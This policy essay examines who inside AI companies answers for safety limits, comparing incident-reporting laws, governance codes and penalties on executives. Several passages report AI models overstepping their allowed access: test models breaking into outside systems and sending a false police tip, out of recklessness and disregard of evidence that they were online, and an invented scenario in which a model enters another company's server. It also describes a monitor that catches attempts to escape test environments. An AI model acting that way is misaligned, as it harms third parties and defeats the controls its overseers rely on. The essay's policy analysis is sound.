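Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it. *California SB 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Reporting*, a section of the state's business law, will give them 72 hours. If such deadlines had applied to the false tip, Anthropic would have reported it six days before California's deadline but about six days after New York's.

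The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Event | When the clock starts | Time for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 24 hours |
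| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | A finding that it has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days |
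| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Awareness that the model was involved | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | Awareness that the model was involved | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Awareness that the model was involved | 15 days |

New York's wording about reasonable belief keeps a company from delaying its deadline by putting off a formal conclusion that an incident has occurred. Several of the deadlines in Anthropic's policy can be delayed that way.

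All these deadlines start only once the company knows something, so none would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip. Nuclear specifications close this gap by requiring checks, and an AI law could do the same by requiring companies to review test transcripts within a set number of days.

The bigger limitation is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. California's definition covers four things. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, both of which count only if someone is hurt or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic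 risk. The false tip, a late test and a missing safeguard all fall outside this definition. Most breaches of a company's own thresholds would therefore not have to be reported unless they led to serious harm. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to report a required shutdown even if nobody was in danger.

An incident report also might not identify who was responsible. California and New York both ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not who was accountable for the limit. Both states also exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. There are good security reasons for keeping some details private, but a regulator could at least ask for a name and keep that private too.

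### Who confirms the repair

After the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic ended the testing process that had sent the tip and added a further check for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An earlier cutoff had applied only to cybersecurity tests and some others Anthropic considered high-risk.

Search Engine Journal reports that the wider cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch this sort of behaviour. The company tested its new measures on the cases it had reported, and they blocked every one. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because staff already knew about those cases. In a harder test, people who did not build the measures would invent new ways for a model to misbehave.

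Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new safeguard that works somewhat like a reactor's automatic shutdown. A program called a classifier watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. But it might not have caught the false tip, because that test was supposed to use the internet.

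Anthropic also let an outside organization, METR, investigate the break-ins, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The access lasts an initial eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. This is much better than an internal review alone. Still, Anthropic decides when its tests go back online, whereas a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit cannot restart until the NRC agrees. Until AI has a regulator with that power, the accountable officer is the obvious person to confirm a repair, provided someone outside the team that made it has tested it first.

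### One breach, hour by hour

This invented example shows how much difference an accountable officer might make. Two companies are each running a long test of a new model over a weekend. The model is allowed to use only an internal copy of some software libraries, but a badly configured server lets it reach the open internet. Both companies have the same alarms and equally good engineers. One has an accountable officer with a deputy on duty, and lets any engineer stop a run that has broken a limit. The other relies on its managers to decide what to do. Italics mark where the second company loses time.

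| Time | With an accountable officer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 20:00 | The model reaches the internet. Nobody notices. | The same. |
| Fri 22:00 | An alert reaches the engineer on call. | The same. |
| Fri 22:10 | The engineer stops the run and phones the deputy. | The engineer asks on the team's chat whether anyone approved the connection. |
| Fri 22:40 | The deputy declares a breach and has security staff preserve the logs. | Nobody has replied. |
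| Fri 23:30 | The test lead asks to restart the run. The deputy refuses, because an exception would protect only the schedule. | The test lead replies that the run has 30 hours left and suggests keeping an eye on it. *80 minutes lost waiting for a reply.* |
| Sat 00:30 | Security staff find that the model has entered another company's server. The deputy phones that company. | The run continues. |
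| Sat 09:00 | The officer has staff check all other tests for the same fault. They stop two. | The head of security sees the chat and wants to stop the run, but it belongs to the research team. *9½ hours lost because nobody senior was looking.* |
| Sat 14:00 | The checks continue. | Managers from research, security and legal hold a call and stop the run. *5 hours lost settling who decides.* |
| Sat 18:00 | The checks finish. | Security staff find the intrusion. |
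| Mon 10:00 | The officer sends the board a written account. | Managers start to discuss whom to tell. *40 hours lost because telling people is nobody's job.* |
| Mon 16:00 | Engineers work on the repair. | The company phones the owner of the server. *6 hours lost agreeing what to say.* |
| Tue 18:00 | Engineers finish the repair. | The test team fixes the connection and restarts the run. |
| Wed 18:00 | An engineer from another team confirms the repair, and the officer lets the run restart. | The run continues. Nobody has checked the other tests. |

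The first company stops the model 10 minutes after the alert and warns the other business after two and a half hours. The second company takes 16 hours to stop the model and 66 hours to give the warning. Nobody at the second company behaves badly. The test lead's suggestion is understandable, since restarting a long run is expensive and the alert might have been a false alarm.

A sceptic could fairly object that permission to stop the run saves most of the first 16 hours, and that a company can give its engineers that permission without naming an officer. A good written procedure and a rota would also help a great deal. The officer makes more difference later, when somebody has to make an embarrassing phone call and then ask whether other tests have the same fault. A procedure can include those steps, but on a Saturday night it is easier to put off a procedure than to ignore a person who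 will have to explain the delay to the board on Monday.

Having an officer also delays the first company, which restarts its run a day later than the second and loses time on two other tests. The officer makes no difference during the first two hours, before the alarm goes off. If it never went off, the two companies might do equally badly.

### How exceptions become normal

A company can deal sensibly with each problem as it comes and still end up accepting risks it would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

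Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back safely with similar damage, it began to look normal. Somewhat worse damage then seemed like a small step, and the engineers found reasons to accept that too. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the procedures and written up their reasoning, and that their idea of an acceptable risk had moved a little at a time, without managers knowingly gambling with lives.

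In July 1985, after an O-ring had failed to seal a joint, NASA's booster project placed a constraint on further launches. The project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. NASA had a named person in charge of the limit, but that did not help because he also granted the waivers and his superiors did not hear about them.

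There are some signs of a similar pattern in AI. Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins partly to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harmful things to finish a task, and partly to a tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. Its technical reports on earlier models had already described milder forms of both. This resembles the early damage to the shuttle's rings, which engineers also saw, studied and wrote up before flying again. But the comparison is easy to make with hindsight. Models have many minor faults that never lead to anything worse, and a company that stopped work for each of them would never finish a model. Anthropic also did the opposite of normalising the problem in October 2026, when it cut off the internet for all its internal evaluations even though it called the impact minimal.

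The 2024 lapses are harder to judge. When Anthropic doubled the interval between tests after missing it once, it may have been correcting a bad deadline or adjusting the rule to fit what it was already doing. Its reason was plausible, and it made the change in public, which is better than keeping the rule and quietly missing it every quarter. But one late round of tests is not much evidence that the interval should be doubled.

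A few rules would make drift easier to spot. Every exception should have an expiry date, and the log should show how many exceptions the company has already made to the same rule. After the third in a year, for example, the board should have to either enforce the rule or openly change it. The officer who granted the earlier exceptions should not decide alone on the next one, since refusing it would mean admitting that the earlier ones were doubtful. The one-hour notice for nuclear plants has a similar benefit, because it gives the NRC a running list of exceptions to check for patterns.

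## What AI law and policy require of named people

AI law places nearly all of its duties on the company, which can usually choose who is accountable for them. It has no equivalent to the personal licences held by the senior operators who approve exceptions at a nuclear plant. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to making particular executives responsible, while American state laws place almost no duties on anyone but the company.

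### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Under Commitment 8 in the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice, companies that sign must define who is responsible for these risks at every level, from the board down to the teams doing the work. The code divides the responsibility into four jobs:

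- oversight of how the company manages risk, normally by a committee of the board or an independent council
- ownership of the risks and of the response to serious incidents, by the executives who run research or products and the managers under them
- support and monitoring, including risk assessments, by at least one executive who does not also run research or products
- assurance to the board that the arrangements are adequate, by someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate

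A company that assigns the jobs this way is presumed to comply, though other arrangements may also be acceptable. Aviation rules give the duty to whoever controls the money, and banking rules protect the people who check. The code's design is good because it does some of both: the head of research shares responsibility for safety, and an executive with no research to defend does the checking. Under the code, companies should also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power.

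Anthropic has signed the code, and its Responsible Scaling Officer also appears to be its chief architect. If that officer were the only executive responsible for support and monitoring, the company would not fit the structure the code describes. Anthropic may have given that job to someone else, but outsiders cannot easily tell, because the company describes how it has allocated responsibility in the framework it sends to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises AI models like its own, and the code does not require it to publish names. Commitment 8 also does not give any of these executives the power to stop work on their own.

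Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that develop these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no matching fine for the executive responsible for the risk. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

### California, New York and Illinois

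California's SB 53 requires a framework that describes the company's thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and its "internal governance practices" to ensure this happens. An officer with a written duty and stop authority would satisfy the last requirement, but a committee that seldom met might too.

SB 53 could still give an officer some legal backing, because a company must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework promised that no model would be released without the safety officer's signature, releasing one without it would break state law. But this also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to leave the promise out.

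SB 53 also makes it harder for senior people to say they did not know about staff concerns. The company must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and it must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in them.

New York came closer to requiring a named person. The original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, included a duty to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to a summary in the National Law Review. Developers would also have had to state their safety requirements specifically enough for people to readily determine whether the developers had followed them. Together, the two duties would have covered a limit that people can check and somebody to answer for it.

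Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the whole earlier article. *The new frontier*, a comparison by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the result as neatly aligned with California's law. That law requires governance practices but not a designated person, so the wording on senior personnel appears to have been removed.

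The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The wording it removed was weaker than it sounds, because "senior personnel" could have meant several people unknown to the public, and the penalties would have fallen on the developer anyway. Still, a regulator could have asked who those people were.

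Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a framework that covers internal governance, much as California's does. Large developers must also file a yearly statement from 2027 with details of their ownership and points of contact, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. However, a point of contact might only pass on letters and need not have any say over a release.

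Illinois's more useful addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, of whether the company has followed its own framework. The public will see a redacted summary, while the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will get the full report. An auditor who finds that a company skipped a test will probably ask whose job it was, although the law doesn't require this, and a company with no answer would look bad to its regulator. The penalties match New York's, and private citizens have no right to sue under the act, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier.

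### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator is to make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

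None of the layers includes an individual officer. The EU code, by contrast, makes executives responsible for the risks their departments create. Under the accord, a committee has the clearest duty to get problems fixed, which again raises the problem of many hands.

Six people signed the accord by name, but on behalf of their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but the company's Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The signature therefore does not show who will answer for the promise.

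The accord has no penalties and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, whether anyone must publish the results, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

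Basu adds that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A board committee in direct contact with the safety team might have heard those warnings, though it is harder to guess whether it would have acted on them.

The companies have since accepted some voluntary dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, since a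 journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The journalist could also ask who leads the internal team, which the companies could easily announce.

### Could an audit expose directors to personal liability?

The accord might still affect individuals through company law. The argument is that once a board committee has a written audit finding that a safeguard doesn't work, its members cannot claim ignorance, and shareholders may be able to sue them personally if they do nothing.

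Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have developed duties for directors known as Caremark duties, after a 1996 case. According to Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Field Guide*, directors must make a good-faith effort to create a system that brings major risks to the board, monitor it, and take reasonable steps when it produces a "red flag". Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company and not to people its products have hurt.

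An audit finding would make a good red flag because it has a date and a list of recipients. But shareholder lawsuits over board oversight are very hard to win. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet because workers had not put back its bolts. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's directors and officers had ignored dozens of red flags. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* explains that the court dismissed the case in August 2026 because the board had robust reporting systems and had used its judgment about the risks. To show bad faith, shareholders need a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, or a warning so clear that ignoring it means consciously disregarding a duty.

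By that standard, directors of AI companies who read an unfavorable audit, ask management for a plan and accept a slow one are probably safe from liability. This is uncertain because, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim about the oversight of AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

The argument is stronger when the audit finding also shows a breach of state law. In the Boeing case, the court distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh, from clear legal obligations, which they must obey. The accord creates no legal obligation, but SB 53 obliges a company to follow its own framework. Directors who knowingly let the company skip a particular test required by the framework could hardly defend that as a business judgment, but they probably could if the framework promised only "appropriate"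 testing. More precise thresholds therefore increase the directors' own legal risk, which gives a board that approves the wording an incentive to keep it vague.

Officers may also face liability. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have a similar duty of oversight within their own areas. A written statement of responsibilities would make it easier to prove what an officer's area was. This would help accountability, but a candidate might reasonably ask for insurance and a guarantee that the company will pay any legal costs.

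### Proposals that would name an officer

The clearest current proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun at least one very large training run. Each developer would have to file a framework with a federal regulator, which would publish it. The developer would also have to "name an officer responsible for the framework's maintenance and implementation."

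The title "Chief Safety Officer" comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how the law might work at a company called Unicorn AI; the blueprint itself does not give the officer a title. Government evaluators, using better tools than the company's, find that a new model has crossed the threshold for cyber attacks, although Unicorn's own tests had placed it just below. A federal examiner sends the findings to the Chief Safety Officer, who has seven days to respond. The company stops using the model internally while it repeats its tests and adds safeguards.

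METR's review of whether Anthropic had crossed its automated research threshold did not require anyone to reply by a deadline or to stop anything. ARI's blueprint, by contrast, would require developers to halt further development or deployment while people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. It would also prevent the federal standards from becoming less protective over time, so the promise an officer answers for would be less likely to be withdrawn.

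But the officer in the blueprint has a duty and little power to carry it out. ARI does not give the officer stop authority, a budget or protection from dismissal, and the penalties it describes fall on the developer. In the story, the Chief Safety Officer mainly receives the regulator's letters. ARI is more specific about the government's role. Only senior federal officials in named offices could order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

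ARI also borrows from the rules for public companies. Developers would report how far they had automated their own research, both quarterly and within four business days of any major change. The chief executive and finance chief of a public company must personally certify its quarterly accounts, but ARI does not include that requirement. It would be worth adding, because the reports would include how much of the AI's work a human had checked, and an executive who had to sign for that figure might want to know how staff arrived at it.

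California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to send the attorney general statements of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Each statement would have had to describe how the signer had verified compliance and which materials they had read. The description of the materials was probably the best part of the rule, because a signer would have found it difficult to write without reading any of them. Earlier drafts would have exposed the signer to a perjury charge, but the legislature removed that provision before the final vote. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which does not require such a signature.

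The companies' own proposals focus on matters other than naming an accountable executive. OpenAI published a federal blueprint in June 2026, the same week as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the blueprint's first element as "reverse federalism", which means writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Copying the current state laws would not add a named officer, because none of them requires one. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, none of which addresses which executive should be accountable for the others: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

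Anthropic had also given a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and it leaked. The bill would let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a dangerous model, including one used only inside the company. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered four main criticisms of the draft, which concerned state law, blocking models, risk thresholds and the lessons of the summer's incidents. None concerned personal accountability. Mowshowitz, who found the draft too weak, warned that the evaluator a company chose would probably be the government's only source of information inside it. An officer legally required to report breaches to the regulator would be a second source, though not an independent one.

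The table compares these rules and proposals by how far they reach an individual.

| Instrument | Status | Person or body named | Named to whom | Penalty on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Executives and bodies for four jobs | The AI Office, through the company's framework | None |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | None |
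| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In force from January 2027 | Apparently no accountable officer | Nobody | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | First duties in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Points of contact | The state's emergency management agency | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | An internal team and a board committee | Nobody | None, though shareholders might sue directors |
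| ARI blueprint | Proposal, August 2026 | An officer responsible for the framework | The federal regulator | None described |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal, November 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The executive who signs the statement | The attorney general | None in the final bill, after the removal of perjury |

### Would such rules favour the largest companies?

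All three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts smaller rivals from those duties. New rules often hurt smaller companies more because large ones can afford compliance departments, and it is natural to suspect the same here because Anthropic supported the Illinois law and OpenAI endorsed it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that more than 200 models will pass the laws' computing threshold by 2030, up from a handful now, but many of their developers may stay below the revenue threshold.

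The revenue threshold also has the opposite fault, because a laboratory with rich backers and no products could train a dangerous model and escape most of the duties. ARI's test, which is based on spending on training, would cover it. Audits and repeated testing are expensive enough to justify some exemptions, but naming an officer costs very little, and any company that can pay for a training run of this size can do it.

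### Would companies just tick the box?

A company could file a name, give that person a form every quarter and change nothing else. Boeing, a discouraging example, reformed its governance and expanded its reporting to the board after two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Workers still left the bolts out of the door plug and made no record of removing them. The reporting systems helped the directors in court more than they helped passengers.

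Audits may not solve this. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The objection has some merit, but companies can do a lot to address it by setting dates and required actions in their frameworks. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, and those details make the check far less subjective.

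Box-ticking is a serious problem for any law that only requires a company to name an officer. A better law would also require the company to give the officer authority and resources, as the American rule on radiation safety officers does for hospitals. An inspector can check for these by looking at the officer's budget or at records of stopped work. Such rules may also last longer than technical ones, because a test for dangerous capabilities can be out of date within months, while the question of who can stop a release will still matter next year.

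David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, without a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Officials would then not have to judge models in advance. But courts award damages after someone has been harmed, and many breaches of a threshold harm nobody at the time. A country could combine product liability with a duty to name an officer, since that duty is not an approval system either.

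### Should federal law override the states?

Companies complain about having to follow different rules in different states, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. Opponents worry that Congress will replace the state laws with something weaker. Cimino argues that federal law should override state law only narrowly, and only if it sets a very strong standard. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's draft did not set one.

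States would lose little on named accountability at present. The greater danger is that a federal law that doesn't require an accountable officer could also stop states from requiring one, as New York nearly did. ARI offers a reasonable compromise: complying with federal law would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well, and states could still go further. If Congress did require an accountable officer, a company could file one name with the federal government to meet any equivalent state rule, which would address most of the complaint about paperwork.

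## Personal consequences and when they deter

The AI laws now in force in the EU and the American states set no penalty for an executive whose company breaks its own safety framework. Laws in other fields make executives certify that a statement is true, or let the authorities fine them, ban them, take back their pay or send them to prison. Whether such measures would change a decision about an AI model depends on how likely the penalty is, how soon it comes and who ends up bearing it.

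### Signing for the truth of a statement

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies to certify every quarterly and annual report. Both must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls that produce the figures, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls. This makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later, because they have also vouched for the controls meant to keep them informed.

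Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the certification was wilful. Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

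An AI company's accountable officer could sign a similar certificate each quarter, stating that they have read the test results, that every safeguard the framework requires is in place, and that they have told the board about every breach they know of. But financial accounts follow detailed standards, whereas a safety framework may promise only "appropriate" testing, which would let an officer truthfully certify almost anything. Certification also does little to make an honest but careless officer more careful.

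### TSB's chief information officer

British bank regulators can fine a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to make their part of the bank follow the rules, without having to prove that the manager lied. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, shows how this test works.

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted it to move to a platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca was accountable for the move and for TSB's dealings with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before joining TSB. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers.

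On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable everything would be ready, though some tests were unfinished. It had received written assurances from three of the four suppliers it considered critical. The fourth arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. Nearly all these assurances had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an update. On 17 April he attested to the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

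TSB made the move that weekend. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Its two regulators also fined it £48.65 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's announcement of Abarca's penalty.

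That penalty came in April 2023, five years after the failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter and had not made TSB formally reassess SABIS when services that had moved earlier ran into trouble. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. The reduced fine was between five and six weeks' pay. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless or had profited from the breach, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date for the move. It considered increasing the fine for deterrence and decided not to.

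An AI executive could easily make the same mistake by approving a test or a release on an outside firm's word. The case suggests that, for an officer, "reasonable steps" include asking for evidence of finished work, finding out who has checked the suppliers' claims, asking again about anything unfinished, and letting the board see the original document. It also shows that a signature may achieve little, because what Abarca signed mostly repeated the supplier's own expectations.

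### How often Britain penalises senior managers

Such penalties are rare. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports only one in the regime's first seven years, a fine of £642,430 in 2018 for Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, over his response to a whistleblower's letter. Abarca was the next to be fined, and in January 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808. JD Supra counted Hunter's case as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second to deal with reasonable steps.

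City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* (2024) reported that the FCA had opened 68 investigations into senior managers since 2017 and closed 35, with two final notices. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) obtained figures showing that the FCA took action in two cases and closed 28 without action between 2022 and October 2024. *A View From The Exchange* (2025), from the law firm Ashurst, reported that the FCA opened seven more investigations into senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025. FCA investigations of all kinds that ended in that period had lasted 62 months on average.

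In September 2026 the FCA banned two former senior managers of Vector Wealth and fined one £269,333 and the other £20,000, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026). The larger fine was for dishonestly acting as a front man for a disqualified director, which is very different from misjudging a test result. In 2026 the FCA also decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust £99,600 for failing to disclose foreign investigations and frozen accounts, but he has taken the case to a tribunal, according to Mondaq's *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings*.

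The regime's most distinctive power, the Duty of Responsibility, lets regulators pursue a manager when the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area. They had brought no cases under it by May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The King’s Speech*. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the idea before the regime began, so regulators have to prove that the manager did not take them. The reforms now under consultation would keep the duty, according to *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) by the law firm Katten.

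These low numbers are hard to interpret. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) points out that a rule punishing only carelessness would, if it worked perfectly, punish nobody, because everyone would take enough care. The PRA also prefers to correct banks through supervision rather than enforcement (Chaplin, *A sea change in regulatory investigations and enforcement*). The FCA's chair has admitted that the FCA used to investigate nearly every case that came in, so some of the 28 were probably weak from the start. Even so, a manager who read these figures would not expect a penalty. An AI regulator that took five years over a case would also be judging a model several generations out of date.

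### Taking back pay

A company can withhold a bonus, whereas a regulator has to collect a fine. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission recover a year's bonuses and profits on share sales from a chief executive or finance chief if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. American courts have held that the misconduct need not be the executive's own. Since late 2023, stock exchanges have also required listed companies to take back incentive pay that executives received because of wrong figures in the previous three years, even if nobody was at fault. Companies are not allowed to reimburse executives for the pay they lose.

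These rules now cover Anthropic, but they concern its accounts, not its safety thresholds. A board could write similar terms into an officer's contract to cover breaches of a safety threshold. The sums could be much larger than British fines because AI executives hold so many shares. Recovery works best on unvested shares, which the company can cancel without suing. It would do little to deter a founder who owns most of their shares outright and whose friends on the board would decide whether to enforce the terms.

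### Criminal liability without intent

American food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable for violations they did not commit or know about. The leading case is *United States v. Park*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore, and when inspectors returned in March 1972, they found improvements but also more signs of rodents. Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates.

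The Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so, but not that he intended it. An executive can argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but the offence can carry up to a year in prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster ran the egg producer responsible for a salmonella outbreak in 2010. A judge sentenced them to three months in prison each, although the government accepted that it had not found that anyone at the company knew the eggs were contaminated.

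The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not cover breaches of an AI safety framework, so a legislature would have to create an offence. The doctrine would suit AI well in one respect, because it offers some protection against scapegoating. An officer with a senior title but no power to stop a release would have a good defence, and prosecutors would have to look higher up, at whoever did have that power. But it seems much harsher to convict someone for missing a danger in an AI model that the best available tests may not detect than for failing to keep rats out of a warehouse, which people have long known how to do.

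### How large a penalty has to be

Economists usually start with a simple comparison. Suppose someone would gain *b* by breaking a rule, and that the authorities would impose a penalty *s* with probability *p*. The penalty deters a person who cares only about the average result if

*p* × *s* > *b*

According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, the closely related formula for setting fines dates back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The fine can often be lower for people who dislike risk, according to the same entry, because they are easier to deter.

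If an executive will gain $50 million from releasing a model on time, and has a one-in-ten chance of being fined for releasing it without the required safeguards, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter them, because a tenth of $500 million is $50 million. Few people could pay that. A gain of $50 million is plausible at these companies. The reported shareholding of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer gains that much when the share price rises by 21 cents.

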